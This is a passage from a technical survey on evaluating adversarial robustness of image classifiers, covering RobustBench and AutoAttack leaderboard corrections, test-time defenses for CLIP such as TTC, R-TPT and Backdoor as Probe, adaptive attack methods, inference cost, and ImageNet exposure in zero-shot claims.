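Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that AutoAttack's result is close to the true robust accuracy. The leaderboard therefore has a second column, "best known robust accuracy", for the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, and anyone can submit a stronger attack.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square, its gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests that the gradients are unreliable. The warning came out of tests on k-Winners-Take-All, a CIFAR-10 defense that kept 18.5% accuracy under all four attacks in Croce and Hein's evaluation. Running Square from 30 random starts instead of one reduced its accuracy to 7.4%.

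The CIFAR boards of RobustBench, as of April 2026, show how large the corrections can be. Values are robust accuracy in percent at 8/255.

| Entry | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
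| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |

Each of these defenses adds a component to a model that was already robust. Under AutoAttack, the component seemed to add 1 to 5 points, but after the correction every modified model scored below the original. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's features, which also removes gradients that attacks rely on, so the evaluators used an attack with substitute gradients. They tested Stable Neural ODE with adversarial images made for the unmodified model. The board doesn't flag the MeanSparse entries as unreliable, which shows that its automatic warning can miss defenses that an adaptive attack breaks.

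Other corrections are tiny. An outside attack called MALT lowered the score of the top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench by 0.01 points, which suggests that AutoAttack already works well on ordinary adversarially trained models.

### The top ImageNet models

As of May 2026, *RobustBench*'s downloadable model list has 30 entries for ImageNet at 4/255, and the full leaderboard has a few more. Swin is a transformer that compares image patches within small windows. The suffixes B and L mean "base" and "large".

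| Rank | Entry | Backbone | Clean | Robust | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | December 2023 |
| 2 | Liu 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | February 2023 |
| 3 | MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80 | 58.92 | June 2024 |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48 | 58.50 | August 2024 |
| 5 | Liu 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 58.48 | February 2023 |
| 6 | MeanSparse | ConvNeXt-L | 77.92 | 58.22 | June 2024 |
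| 7 | Singh 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 77.00 | 57.70 | 2023 |

The top seven models are within 2 points of one another, and first and second differ by 6 images out of 5,000. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, has the highest clean accuracy of the seven, but the attack overturns 28% of its correct answers, compared with 24% for MIMIR.

The list doesn't show which models used extra training data, although the CIFAR boards do, because extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. A reader therefore can't tell whether a better ImageNet score comes from a better method or more images.

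*VanillaBench* criticizes RobustBench for leaving out ordinary, non-robust models as a reference. The ImageNet list does include one, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. All seven models above have higher clean accuracy, but they use larger and newer networks. Measuring how much clean accuracy they lost in exchange for robustness would require comparing them with an ordinary Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L.

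The newest dated entry is from September 2024, so the list is not a reliable guide to the best published result. It omits ViT-g, a very large vision transformer trained on the web dataset DataComp-1B. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that this model beat the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. If the previous record was the 59.56% in second place above, the new model scores about 71%.

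### How the best score rose

The oldest ResNet-50 in the list, from 2019, scores 29.22%. Another from 2020, designed for fast training, scores 26.24%. The table shows the best score from then on, by paper date.

| Date | Entry | Backbone | Clean | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Engstrom 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56 | 29.22 | – |
| 2020 | Salman 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 5.7 |
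| 2020 | Salman 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 | 38.14 | 3.2 |
| September 2022 | Debenedetti 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76 | 47.60 | 9.5 |
| February 2023 | Liu 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | 12.0 |
| December 2023 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 0.1 |

Part of the rise in robust accuracy comes from better clean accuracy, but most of it comes from greater resistance to the attack. The attack turned 53% of the first model's correct answers into wrong ones. If that share had stayed the same while clean accuracy rose to MIMIR's level, robust accuracy would have reached only 37%.

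Training seems to explain more of the variation in scores than architecture does. "Training" here covers everything except the backbone, including pretraining and data, which the list doesn't separate. Swin-B models from four papers score between 38.30% and 56.16%, a difference of almost 18 points, and the three ResNet-50 models differ by almost 9. In Singh and colleagues' ℓ∞ results for ConvNeXt-T, heavy data augmentation also added more than the convolutional stem did.

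Model size has a moderate effect. Going from the base to the large version adds 3.4 points for Liu 2023's Swin and 2.7 for its ConvNeXt. The two families differ by less, 1.1 points for the large versions and 0.3 for the base versions, although Swin is a transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

These comparisons don't explain the 9.5-point jump from WideResNet to XCiT, because both the network and the training changed. The same is true of Wang's 11.4 points, because that model was both larger and trained on far more data.

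### Are the attacks unrealistically strong?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack changes images so much that a simple detector could detect the altered images, and that results on small images don't generalize to larger ones. They mainly criticize the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, but they also tested ImageNet images reduced to 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128 pixels.

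They attacked a WideResNet-28-10 that had no adversarial training, then trained detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. The detectors use a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns and measures the strength of each. One detector analyzes only the image, while the other analyzes the classifier's internal features, where an attack leaves clearer traces. An attack counts as successful only if it fools the classifier and the detector misses it.

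On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image, but the image-only detector caught every attack. It missed 53% of DeepFool images and 43% of those from the original CW attack. Both search for the smallest change that causes an error, while AutoAttack's APGD tends to use the whole budget, which makes its changes easier to detect.

The result depends heavily on the budget. The table gives the figures for AutoAttack on 128×128 ImageNet images. False alarms are clean images that the detector wrongly flags. Lorenz and colleagues don't list them, but they follow from the published F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms.

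| Budget | Image-only: attacks missed | Image-only: false alarms | Features: attacks missed | Features: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 33% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 4/255 | 17% | 46% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2/255 | 41% | 47% | 1% | 21% |
| 1/255 | 47% | 50% | 7% | 38% |

At 4/255, the budget of the ImageNet track, the image-only detector flags almost half of clean images and still misses 17% of the attacks. At 1/255, it is barely better than chance. The feature detector is much better, and at 4/255 it would be a real obstacle to an attacker who didn't know about it. But at 1/255, the budget used in much CLIP research, it flags 38% of clean images, a rate that would make it useless in most applications.

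The image-only detector also missed fewer attacks on larger images. At 8/255, it missed 11% of attacks at 32×32, 4% at 64×64 and 0.7% at 128×128. At 4/255, the miss rate fell proportionally less, from 27% to 19% to 17%. This effect of resolution is a reason not to judge ImageNet models by CIFAR-10 results, but it doesn't count against the ImageNet track, which already uses larger images.

The main reply to the criticism is that detection belongs to a different threat model. RobustBench measures how a classifier responds to every allowed change when the attacker knows the model completely. If an operator adds a detector, it becomes part of the system, so a white-box attacker would know about it too and look for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector. Lorenz and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to the detector, so their figures apply only to attackers who are unaware of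 it. They also attacked only an undefended network, while nearly every model in the ImageNet list is robust.

Their broader point about practical security is sound, and the maintainers of RobustBench largely agree, warning that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. Norm-bounded attacks can be realistic when someone submits a digital image directly, but attacks on physical objects are usually quite different.

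The criticism still influences how researchers test models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, cites it as one reason for using FGSM and PGD. The other is that AutoAttack reduces nearly all non-robust models to less than 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to rank. Weaker attacks separate those models, but not necessarily by their true robustness. Two training setups in the comparison scored better under FGSM and PGD while their accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, although the differences were not statistically significant.

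### What carries over to CLIP

None of the 30 models in the list is a CLIP model or other zero-shot classifier, although the entry conditions don't rule them out. With fixed prompts, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model is deterministic, has useful gradients and contains no optimization loop, so the same code could test it.

Zero-shot models can already be roughly compared with those on the leaderboard. TeCoA (4/255) with the ViT-L/14 encoder has 44.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would put it 21st, between two sizes of XCiT. FARE (4/255), at 33.3%, would come 27th, just below a supervised ViT-B. Schlarmann and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the leaderboard's test could give slightly lower scores. TeCoA has a larger encoder than Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with a convolutional stem, but its robust accuracy is 10 points lower, probably partly because its adversarial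 fine-tuning lasted only two epochs.

The leaderboard's format leaves out information that a reader needs about a zero-shot model. Each entry's data file gives the architecture, the budget, the accuracy figures, the number of forward passes and whether the model used extra data. It has no field for prompts, so the same CLIP weights with two sets of templates would look like two different models. It also doesn't record whether a model was trained on ImageNet labels. Supervised ImageNet classifiers don't need that field, but leaving it out would hide the main difference between TeCoA and FARE. The extra-data field wouldn't distinguish them, since it would have the same value for every CLIP model.

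The leaderboard also omits accuracy on other datasets. It would rank TeCoA (4/255) far ahead of FARE (4/255), even though FARE does better on average across the other datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues tested.

Researchers evaluating CLIP models can use the protocol without submitting a model. If they ran standard AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 5,000 images, they could compare their ImageNet scores directly with those of the supervised models. They could report the prompts, training data and other datasets alongside these scores.

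## Defenses that act at test time

A test-time defense alters the image, the prompt or the model's weights during each prediction. RobustBench's protocol suits classifiers that process every image in the same fixed way, and its entry conditions exclude most test-time defenses. Scores for these defenses therefore come mainly from the papers that propose them or from papers on rival defenses.

Let $f$ be the bare model, meaning CLIP without the defense, and let $T$ be a procedure that alters the image. The operator's system is then

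$$F(x) = f(T(x)).$$

When a defense $T$ transforms the input before the model $f$ classifies it, the system's robust accuracy depends on whether any allowed change $\delta$ makes $f(T(x+\delta))$ wrong. An attack on the bare model searches instead for a $\delta$ that makes $f(x+\delta)$ wrong.

Suppose a defense mirrors every image before CLIP classifies it. A perturbation computed for the unmirrored image lands in the wrong places, so CLIP would probably classify many attacked images correctly again. But an attacker who knows about the mirroring can compute the perturbation on the mirrored image and mirror the result back. The defended system is exactly as easy to fool as CLIP alone is on mirrored images, so the apparent gain in robustness isn't real.

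A defended system's accuracy on images crafted against the bare model is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because every attacked image lies within the budget. The bound can be far too high because the attack did not target the full system.

### What the attacker knows

Evaluations of test-time defenses assume one of three levels of knowledge:

- An unaware attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know that a defense exists. The evaluator attacks the bare model and passes the resulting images to the defended system.
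- A transfer attacker knows of the defense but still computes the perturbations on the bare model, perhaps because the full system is too slow to attack. This attacker can keep raising the loss after the first mistake, try several losses, and use any image that fools the defended system.
- An adaptive attacker computes the perturbations on the whole system, including the defense.

All three attackers use the model's weights and gradients, so a paper can describe any of them as "white-box". *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) uses the term for full access to the defense, meaning that the attacker knows the test-time procedure and the weights of every model involved, but not the state of the random number generator.

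### Test-time Counterattacks

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) proposed Test-time Counterattacks (TTC) in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. TTC needs no training, labels or second model. It relies on what Xing and colleagues call "false stability", meaning that a little random noise moves the embeddings of PGD-attacked images less than those of clean images. They argue that PGD has already pushed the image in the directions to which the encoder responds most, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions.

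With $\phi$ for the image encoder, TTC works as follows:

1. Add random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and measure the relative shift of the embedding,
$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still added.
3. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point $\phi(x)$, without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255.
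4. Average the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, giving later ones more weight. With the default settings, the weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%.
5. Add this average to the image and classify the result.

The counterattack moves an image's embedding away from its starting point without any information about the correct class. This is likely to help if an attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, but it is more likely to do harm if the image is clean, which is why TTC has a threshold.

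Xing and colleagues tested TTC against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and ran 10-step PGD on the undefended model. They used two counterattack steps at an attack budget of 1/255 and five at 4/255.

| Budget | Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | CLIP | 59.69 | 1.15 | 61.51 | 2.70 |
| 1/255 | CLIP with TTC | 49.39 | 38.41 | 59.75 | 39.17 |
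| 4/255 | CLIP | 59.69 | 0.00 | 61.51 | 0.09 |
| 4/255 | CLIP with TTC | 34.00 | 12.68 | 55.99 | 20.63 |

The stronger setting lowers clean accuracy by 5.52 points on average, but by 25.69 points on ImageNet. Clean ImageNet images have unusually low values of $\tau$, so TTC misclassifies more of them as attacked and counterattacks them. An operator has to choose the number of steps without knowing the attacker's budget, and preparing for 4/255 lowers clean accuracy even if no attack occurs.

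On ImageNet at 1/255, TTC scores 17 points higher than PMG-AFT (21.43%), the best of three adversarially fine-tuned models in the same comparison. The two tests are not equally hard, however, because PGD attacks the complete defense when the model is fine-tuned, but with TTC it attacks only the underlying model, without the test-time procedure.

Another baseline in the comparison, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), suggests that this difference matters. TTE averages CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of the image and scores 31.01% on ImageNet, also well above every fine-tuned model. An adaptive attacker could average the gradient over the same nine versions, so much of this score may reflect how fragile the attacked images are.

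The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* describes an adaptive attack on TTC. The attack approximates TTC's counterattack with a single step from random noise and runs PGD on the loss of the counterattacked image. The supplement states that this attack may break the defense, but does not report TTC's accuracy under it.

### R-TPT and Backdoor as Probe

Some defenses tune the prompt for each image. *TAPT* (2024) does this to realign an attacked image's embedding with the correct text. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines prompt tuning with a vote. It creates 64 randomly altered views of the image and selects those on which CLIP is most confident. It then takes one gradient step on the prompt to make the prediction for each selected view more confident.

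Earlier prompt-tuning methods made the average prediction across views more confident, which also pulled the views' predictions toward one another and therefore toward that of the misleading attacked image. R-TPT drops the part of the objective that pulls them together. Its final prediction is an average over all the views, weighted by how close each view's embedding is to those of its nearest neighbors. The attacked original is usually an outlier, so its weight is close to zero.

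Most of R-TPT's gain comes from voting across views. On ImageNet, CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scores 0.1% under attack. Earlier prompt tuning alone raises this to 0.3%, a plain average over the views to 40.1%, and R-TPT to 47.7%. *SS-TPT* (2026) builds on this by measuring the quality of each view, so it needs fewer views.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, change the model itself to detect attacks. They plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that links a trigger in the input to a chosen output. Backdoors are normally planted by attackers. The defense, BaP, uses 1,000 attacked ImageNet images to measure how PGD shifts the activations in one layer of the encoder. It then edits that layer's weights so that a similar shift produces a strong signal in a direction the defender has chosen.

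If the signal exceeds a threshold, BaP corrects the image. Two steps move the embedding away from its starting point, as in TTC, and a third moves the layer's activations toward those typical of clean images. The two steps that resemble TTC contribute most to robustness. Without them, average robust accuracy over 16 datasets falls from 52.3% to 22.3%.

The table lists the assumptions behind each ImageNet result. The R-TPT paper gives the budget only as "1.0", which presumably means 1/255. BaP's results are for ViT-B/16.

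| Defense | What the attacker knows | Attack | Clean accuracy, without and with the defense | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | CLIP's weights, not the defense | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 59.7 → 49.4 | 38.4 |
| TTC | CLIP's weights, not the defense | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 59.7 → 34.0 | 12.7 |
| R-TPT | CLIP's weights, not the defense | PGD, 7 steps, 1/255 | 58.2 → 60.9 | 47.7 |
| BaP | The edited weights, not the detector or the correction | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 63.9 → 60.3 | 39.6 |
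| BaP | The edited weights and the detector, not the correction | PGD with a penalty for triggering the detector, 10 steps, 1/255 | 63.9 → 60.3 | 27.2 |

BaP's last row is the only result here from an attack designed for the defense. The attack raises the edited model's loss while trying to keep the detector's signal below the threshold, and it lowers robust accuracy by 12.4 points. It is only partly adaptive because it doesn't compute gradients through the correction. The missing gradients don't matter for images that evade the detector, since the correction never runs on them. For images that trigger the detector, a fully adaptive attack might find a perturbation that survives the correction.

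Wang and colleagues ran this attack with four penalty strengths, and the model still classified 39.6%, 34.0%, 27.2% and 34.7% of images correctly. They don't report the share it classified correctly under all four, which can't be higher than 27.2% and is probably lower.

The adaptive result also shows that the paper's tests at a larger budget were too weak. Seven attacks at 4/255, with 50 steps each, left BaP with 34.6% to 42.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The adaptive attack, which included the detector, reduced robust accuracy to 27.2% at 1/255 with 10 steps. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the value at 4/255 can't exceed 27.2%, apart from small effects of BaP's random starting noise.

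In the same paper, Wang and colleagues test TTC at 4/255 with attacks that lower the image's similarity to the correct text. TTC keeps 2.7% accuracy on ImageNet under the PGD version and 0.3% under targeted APGD, which they label AutoAttack. This comparison may be unfair to TTC. Xing and colleagues had increased the number of counterattack steps for the larger budget, but Wang and colleagues probably didn't, since TTC's clean accuracy is the same as in the tests at 1/255.

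### Gradient masking

RobustBench excludes certain features because they make gradients unreliable. Many test-time defenses have these features, so gradient masking is a common risk. For example, gradients can vanish or explode when backpropagated through a long optimization loop.

Anti-adversary, a defense that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated, changes each image so that the classifier becomes more confident in the class it already predicts. Apart from numerical errors, this can't change any prediction, so it can't make the model more robust. But it flattens the loss, which hinders PGD and even Square, since Square relies on changes in the class scores. The original paper reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defense.

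Some patterns in published results suggest masking. One-step FGSM may do more damage than many-step PGD, or an attack designed for the defense may do less damage than one transferred from the undefended model. Either result means the attack that should be stronger has failed.

### What an adaptive evaluation needs

The attacker needs a gradient through the whole procedure. If every step is differentiable, software can compute the gradient automatically, though memory and time grow with the number of iterations. Otherwise the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense to get the output but computes the gradient as if the defense were a simpler function. This is usually the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged.

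BPDA only approximates the gradient, but that can be enough to sharply reduce a defense's accuracy. Croce and colleagues rebuilt a defense that corrects a network's internal activations by gradient descent. Its original paper had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible. The defense kept 34.5% accuracy against adversarial images made with PGD on the undefended model, 9.5% against PGD with BPDA, and 5.6% against APGD with BPDA.

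If a defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). One of the re-evaluated defenses adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model. Against this defense, Croce and colleagues averaged 200 draws at each of ten APGD steps, and its accuracy fell from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

Averaging over a defense's randomness doesn't guarantee a strong attack. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) defends chat models by rephrasing a question, splitting it into smaller ones and combining the answers. On a visual question-answering test, it scored 75% under ordinary PGD, 72% when the attack averaged over rephrasings and 70% when it averaged over ways of splitting the question. It still scored 74% when the attack averaged over both, although that attack accounted for more of the defense's randomness. The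 lowest of these figures is the best estimate of the defense's robustness.

An evaluator should also transfer attacks from the bare model, because masking can make an adaptive attack fail. Transferring from AutoAttack requires care because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one, so if the bare model is already robust, most of the transferred images are clean. Stable Neural ODE, whose CIFAR-10 leaderboard score also needed correcting, scored 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss images from APGD. The bare model scored 53.9%, so the defense made it slightly less robust. Clean images are hardly a problem when the defense is added to the original CLIP, which AutoAttack nearly always fools, but they matter when it is added to TeCoA or FARE.

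For TTC, an adaptive evaluation could run the real counterattack at every PGD step, use BPDA for the gradient and average over the starting noise. The attack should also try to keep $\tau$ above 0.2, so that the counterattack never starts. TTC would then add only random noise to the image, and with random noise alone CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 1.77% in Xing and colleagues' tests. It is unknown whether an attacker can both fool CLIP and stay above the threshold with a perturbation of at most 1/255, but the similar attack on BaP's detector partly succeeded.

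### The precedent from 2022

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine test-time defenses in this way. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at 2/255. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column compares prediction time with the bare model's.

| Defense | Reported | Re-evaluated | Bare model | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
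| Closed-loop control | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purification by Qian (2021) | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Attack reversal | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The "reported" figure for closed-loop control is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test, since the original paper claimed 50%.

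Every defense scored lower than reported, and four lost more than half of their reported accuracy. Four others (Stable Neural ODE, Hedge Defense, AID-Purifier and attack reversal) made a robust model less robust. These results are for small images and older classifiers, so they can't be used to predict what an adaptive attack would do to TTC or R-TPT. With adaptive denoising, a model with no robustness of its own still classified a third of the images correctly, so a gain over undefended CLIP could also be partly real.

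Hedge Defense is the closest precedent for TTC, as Xing and colleagues note. It also runs PGD on the incoming image, but raises the loss summed over all classes instead of moving the embedding. When Croce and colleagues tested it on one robust model using attacks made against the undefended model, it seemed to add 2.9 points of robust accuracy. Once they added attacks on the defense itself, robust accuracy was 2.0 points lower than the undefended model's. TTC adds 4.3 points to TeCoA's ImageNet accuracy at 1/255, but this gain was measured only with attacks made against the undefended model, so it is weak evidence that TTC makes TeCoA more robust.

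### If the attacker doesn't know of the defense

Sheng and colleagues justify their choice of attack by arguing that real attackers rely on public models and don't know what procedure the victim uses. This reasonably describes some attackers. Many operators use one of a few public CLIP models, so an attacker can prepare images against those weights and try them on many services.

The argument supports the claim that images made to fool public CLIP often don't fool a system with R-TPT. It doesn't support the claim that the system has 47.7% robust accuracy at 1/255, which would mean that no change within that budget could fool it on 47.7% of images. A paper that tests only attackers unaware of the defense could report its result as "accuracy under attacks transferred from CLIP", in a separate column from the results of fine-tuned models.

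Even the narrower claim, about an attacker unaware of the procedure, applies only if the attacker can't query the system or can do so only a limited number of times. An attacker who doesn't know the procedure may still be able to send images to the system and observe its outputs. RayS needs only the predicted label, and Square needs only the class scores, so both can attack the whole system without knowledge of how it works. Secrecy is also hard to maintain for a published defense, and both the TTC and R-TPT papers come with public code.

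### Inference cost

A test-time defense adds time to every prediction, whereas adversarial fine-tuning adds time only during training. Wang and colleagues measured the time added per prediction on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The accuracy figures below, from the same paper, are for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet under 10-step PGD at 1/255.

| System | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Time per image (ms) | Relative to CLIP |
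|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1× |
| TTE | 66.2 | 23.2 | 5.4 | 1.6× |
| TTC | 40.9 | 27.8 | 34.2 | 10× |
| BaP | 60.3 | 39.6 | 30.6 | 9× |
| R-TPT | 66.7 | 51.0 | 176.3 | 52× |

R-TPT has the best accuracy in both accuracy columns, but takes 52 times as long as CLIP. TTC scores 4.6 points more than TTE under attack, but takes six times as long and loses 25 points of clean accuracy. Readers need the last two columns to tell whether a higher score came from a better idea or from more computation. An operator could instead use the same computation to run a larger encoder.

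BaP's average time per image depends on the proportion of images that are attacked. BaP takes 3.75 ms for a clean image and 57.37 ms for an attacked one, and the 30.6 ms in the table assumes equal numbers of each. With few attacks, BaP would be nearly as fast as CLIP. But an attacker could slow the service down by sending images that trigger the correction, since each takes about 15 times as long as a clean one.

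Some of this computation is adjustable. Sheng and colleagues reduced R-TPT from 64 views to 16 on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. The time per image fell from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds on their older graphics card, while robust accuracy fell only from 41.0% to 40.0%. The training-time defense they compared it with took 208 seconds to train and scored 39.4%. R-TPT with 64 views would exceed that training time after about 360 images.

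A slow defense is also harder to test. An adaptive attack on R-TPT with 100 steps and 16 random draws per step would run the defense 1,600 times for each image. At 176 ms per run, that is almost five minutes per image, or 16 days for RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card, even if computing a gradient took no longer than making a prediction. Evaluators may therefore use fewer images, steps or draws. Using fewer steps or draws weakens the attack, which can make a slow defense look more robust than it is.

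## When an ImageNet result is zero-shot

TTC and R-TPT leave CLIP's weights unchanged, so neither defense trains on ImageNet before its ImageNet test. Adversarial fine-tuning needs training images, which researchers often take from ImageNet. The resulting models still classify by comparing images with class names, so papers call them zero-shot classifiers. But a model trained on 1.28 million labeled ImageNet photographs has an advantage on ImageNet that it won't have on a new task.

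### Four degrees of exposure

| Data used for adversarial training | Examples | Exposure to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images and labels | TeCoA | All 1,000 classes, with names |
| ImageNet images without labels | FARE | All 1,000 classes, without names |
| TinyImageNet images and labels | PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR | At most 200 of the classes, with names |
| Web images and their captions | AdvFLYP, ΔCLIP | Only stray copies of ImageNet photographs |

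FARE needs no labels, so it could train on any collection of images, but Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep their results comparable with TeCoA's.

AdvFLYP, the method proposed in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trains on one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The researchers measure robust accuracy on TinyImageNet after every epoch and stop training after ten epochs without improvement. They therefore use labeled images of ImageNet classes to help choose which version of the model to keep, although the model never trains on those images.

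A method's name is not enough to determine whether the model was trained on ImageNet. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR were originally trained on TinyImageNet, but *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* both retrain them on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, PMG-AFT scores 7.90% on ImageNet in the UCAT paper, which trained it on TinyImageNet, and 37.17% in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which trained it on ImageNet. The two papers ran different versions of AutoAttack, so the difference in training data may not explain the whole gap.

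An experiment without any attacks isolates the effect of the training data. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 ordinary images, either from the web with captions or from ImageNet with labels (100 per class). Fine-tuning on the ImageNet images raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.75% to 67.19%, but lowered average accuracy on 14 other datasets by 1.6 points. With the web images, both accuracies stayed within about 0.1 points of the original model's.

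The same paper compares three kinds of adversarial training data. For the middle row below, an image-captioning model generated a description of every ImageNet training image, and CLIP was trained on these descriptions instead of the labels. The values are percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training data | ImageNet | 14 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels (PMG-AFT) | 37.17 | 33.89 |
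| ImageNet with generated captions | 34.34 | 36.93 |
| Web images with captions (AdvFLYP) | 29.47 | 37.74 |

Accuracy on ImageNet falls as exposure to it decreases, while accuracy on other datasets rises. The last two rows use the same loss, so the 4.9-point difference between them on ImageNet comes from the data. PMG-AFT uses a different loss, so comparing the first two rows mixes the effects of labels and training method.

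### TinyImageNet as a training set

TinyImageNet is popular for fine-tuning because it has only 100,000 images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million. Papers that train on it usually list ImageNet among their zero-shot test sets. This is partly justified, since at least 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are not in TinyImageNet.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* allows a direct comparison because it trains the same methods on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Training lasted ten epochs on TinyImageNet and one on ImageNet, so the models processed similar numbers of images (1 million and 1.28 million). The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the ViT-B/32 encoder under 100-step PGD at 1/255. The averages are calculated from the individual results on the 14 datasets that appear in both tests. Neither ImageNet nor TinyImageNet is among those 14.

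| Method | ImageNet, after TinyImageNet training | ImageNet, after ImageNet training | 14 others, after TinyImageNet training | 14 others, after ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 16.0 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 15.0 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 33.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 21.1 | 30.3 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| FARE | 10.5 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 32.0 |

All four methods gain 9 to 15 points on ImageNet when they train on it. Some of this gain reflects better training in general, because ImageNet's pictures are more varied and sharper. The gain on the other 14 datasets is a rough measure of that general effect. TeCoA gains 12.6 points on ImageNet but only 5.4 on the other datasets, so about 7 points of its gain are specific to ImageNet. The ImageNet-specific gain is about 10 points for PMG-AFT and 12 for TGA-ZSR, but only 2 for FARE, the one method that ignores the labels. The labels therefore seem to contribute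 more to this gain than the photographs do.

Training on TinyImageNet doesn't necessarily improve a model's ImageNet results. The undefended baseline in this comparison is a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean TinyImageNet images. It scores 79.0% on TinyImageNet but only 44.4% on clean ImageNet images, where the original CLIP with the same encoder scores about 60%. Training on a small set of classes can evidently damage a model's ability to recognize other classes.

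When a model has been trained on TinyImageNet, its ImageNet score combines results on classes it has seen with results on new ones. An evaluator could report a separate score for each group, while keeping all 1,000 class names as possible answers. The score on the new classes would be much closer to a zero-shot result.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* lists TinyImageNet as one of 15 zero-shot datasets for its models trained on ImageNet. This is harder to defend than calling ImageNet zero-shot for models trained on TinyImageNet, because TinyImageNet's classes come from ImageNet.

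### ImageNet images in web data

ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so a large web dataset may contain copies of the test images. A copy would have a caption instead of an ImageNet label, but the caption might well name the object in the picture.

The possible effect is easy to bound. Suppose a share $d$ of the test images has copies in the training data, and the model's robust accuracy on the remaining images is $a$. Even if the model withstands every attack on the copied images, measured accuracy is at most

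$$(1-d)\,a + d = a + d(1-a).$$

With $d$ = 5% and $a$ = 40%, copies can raise the score by at most 3 points.

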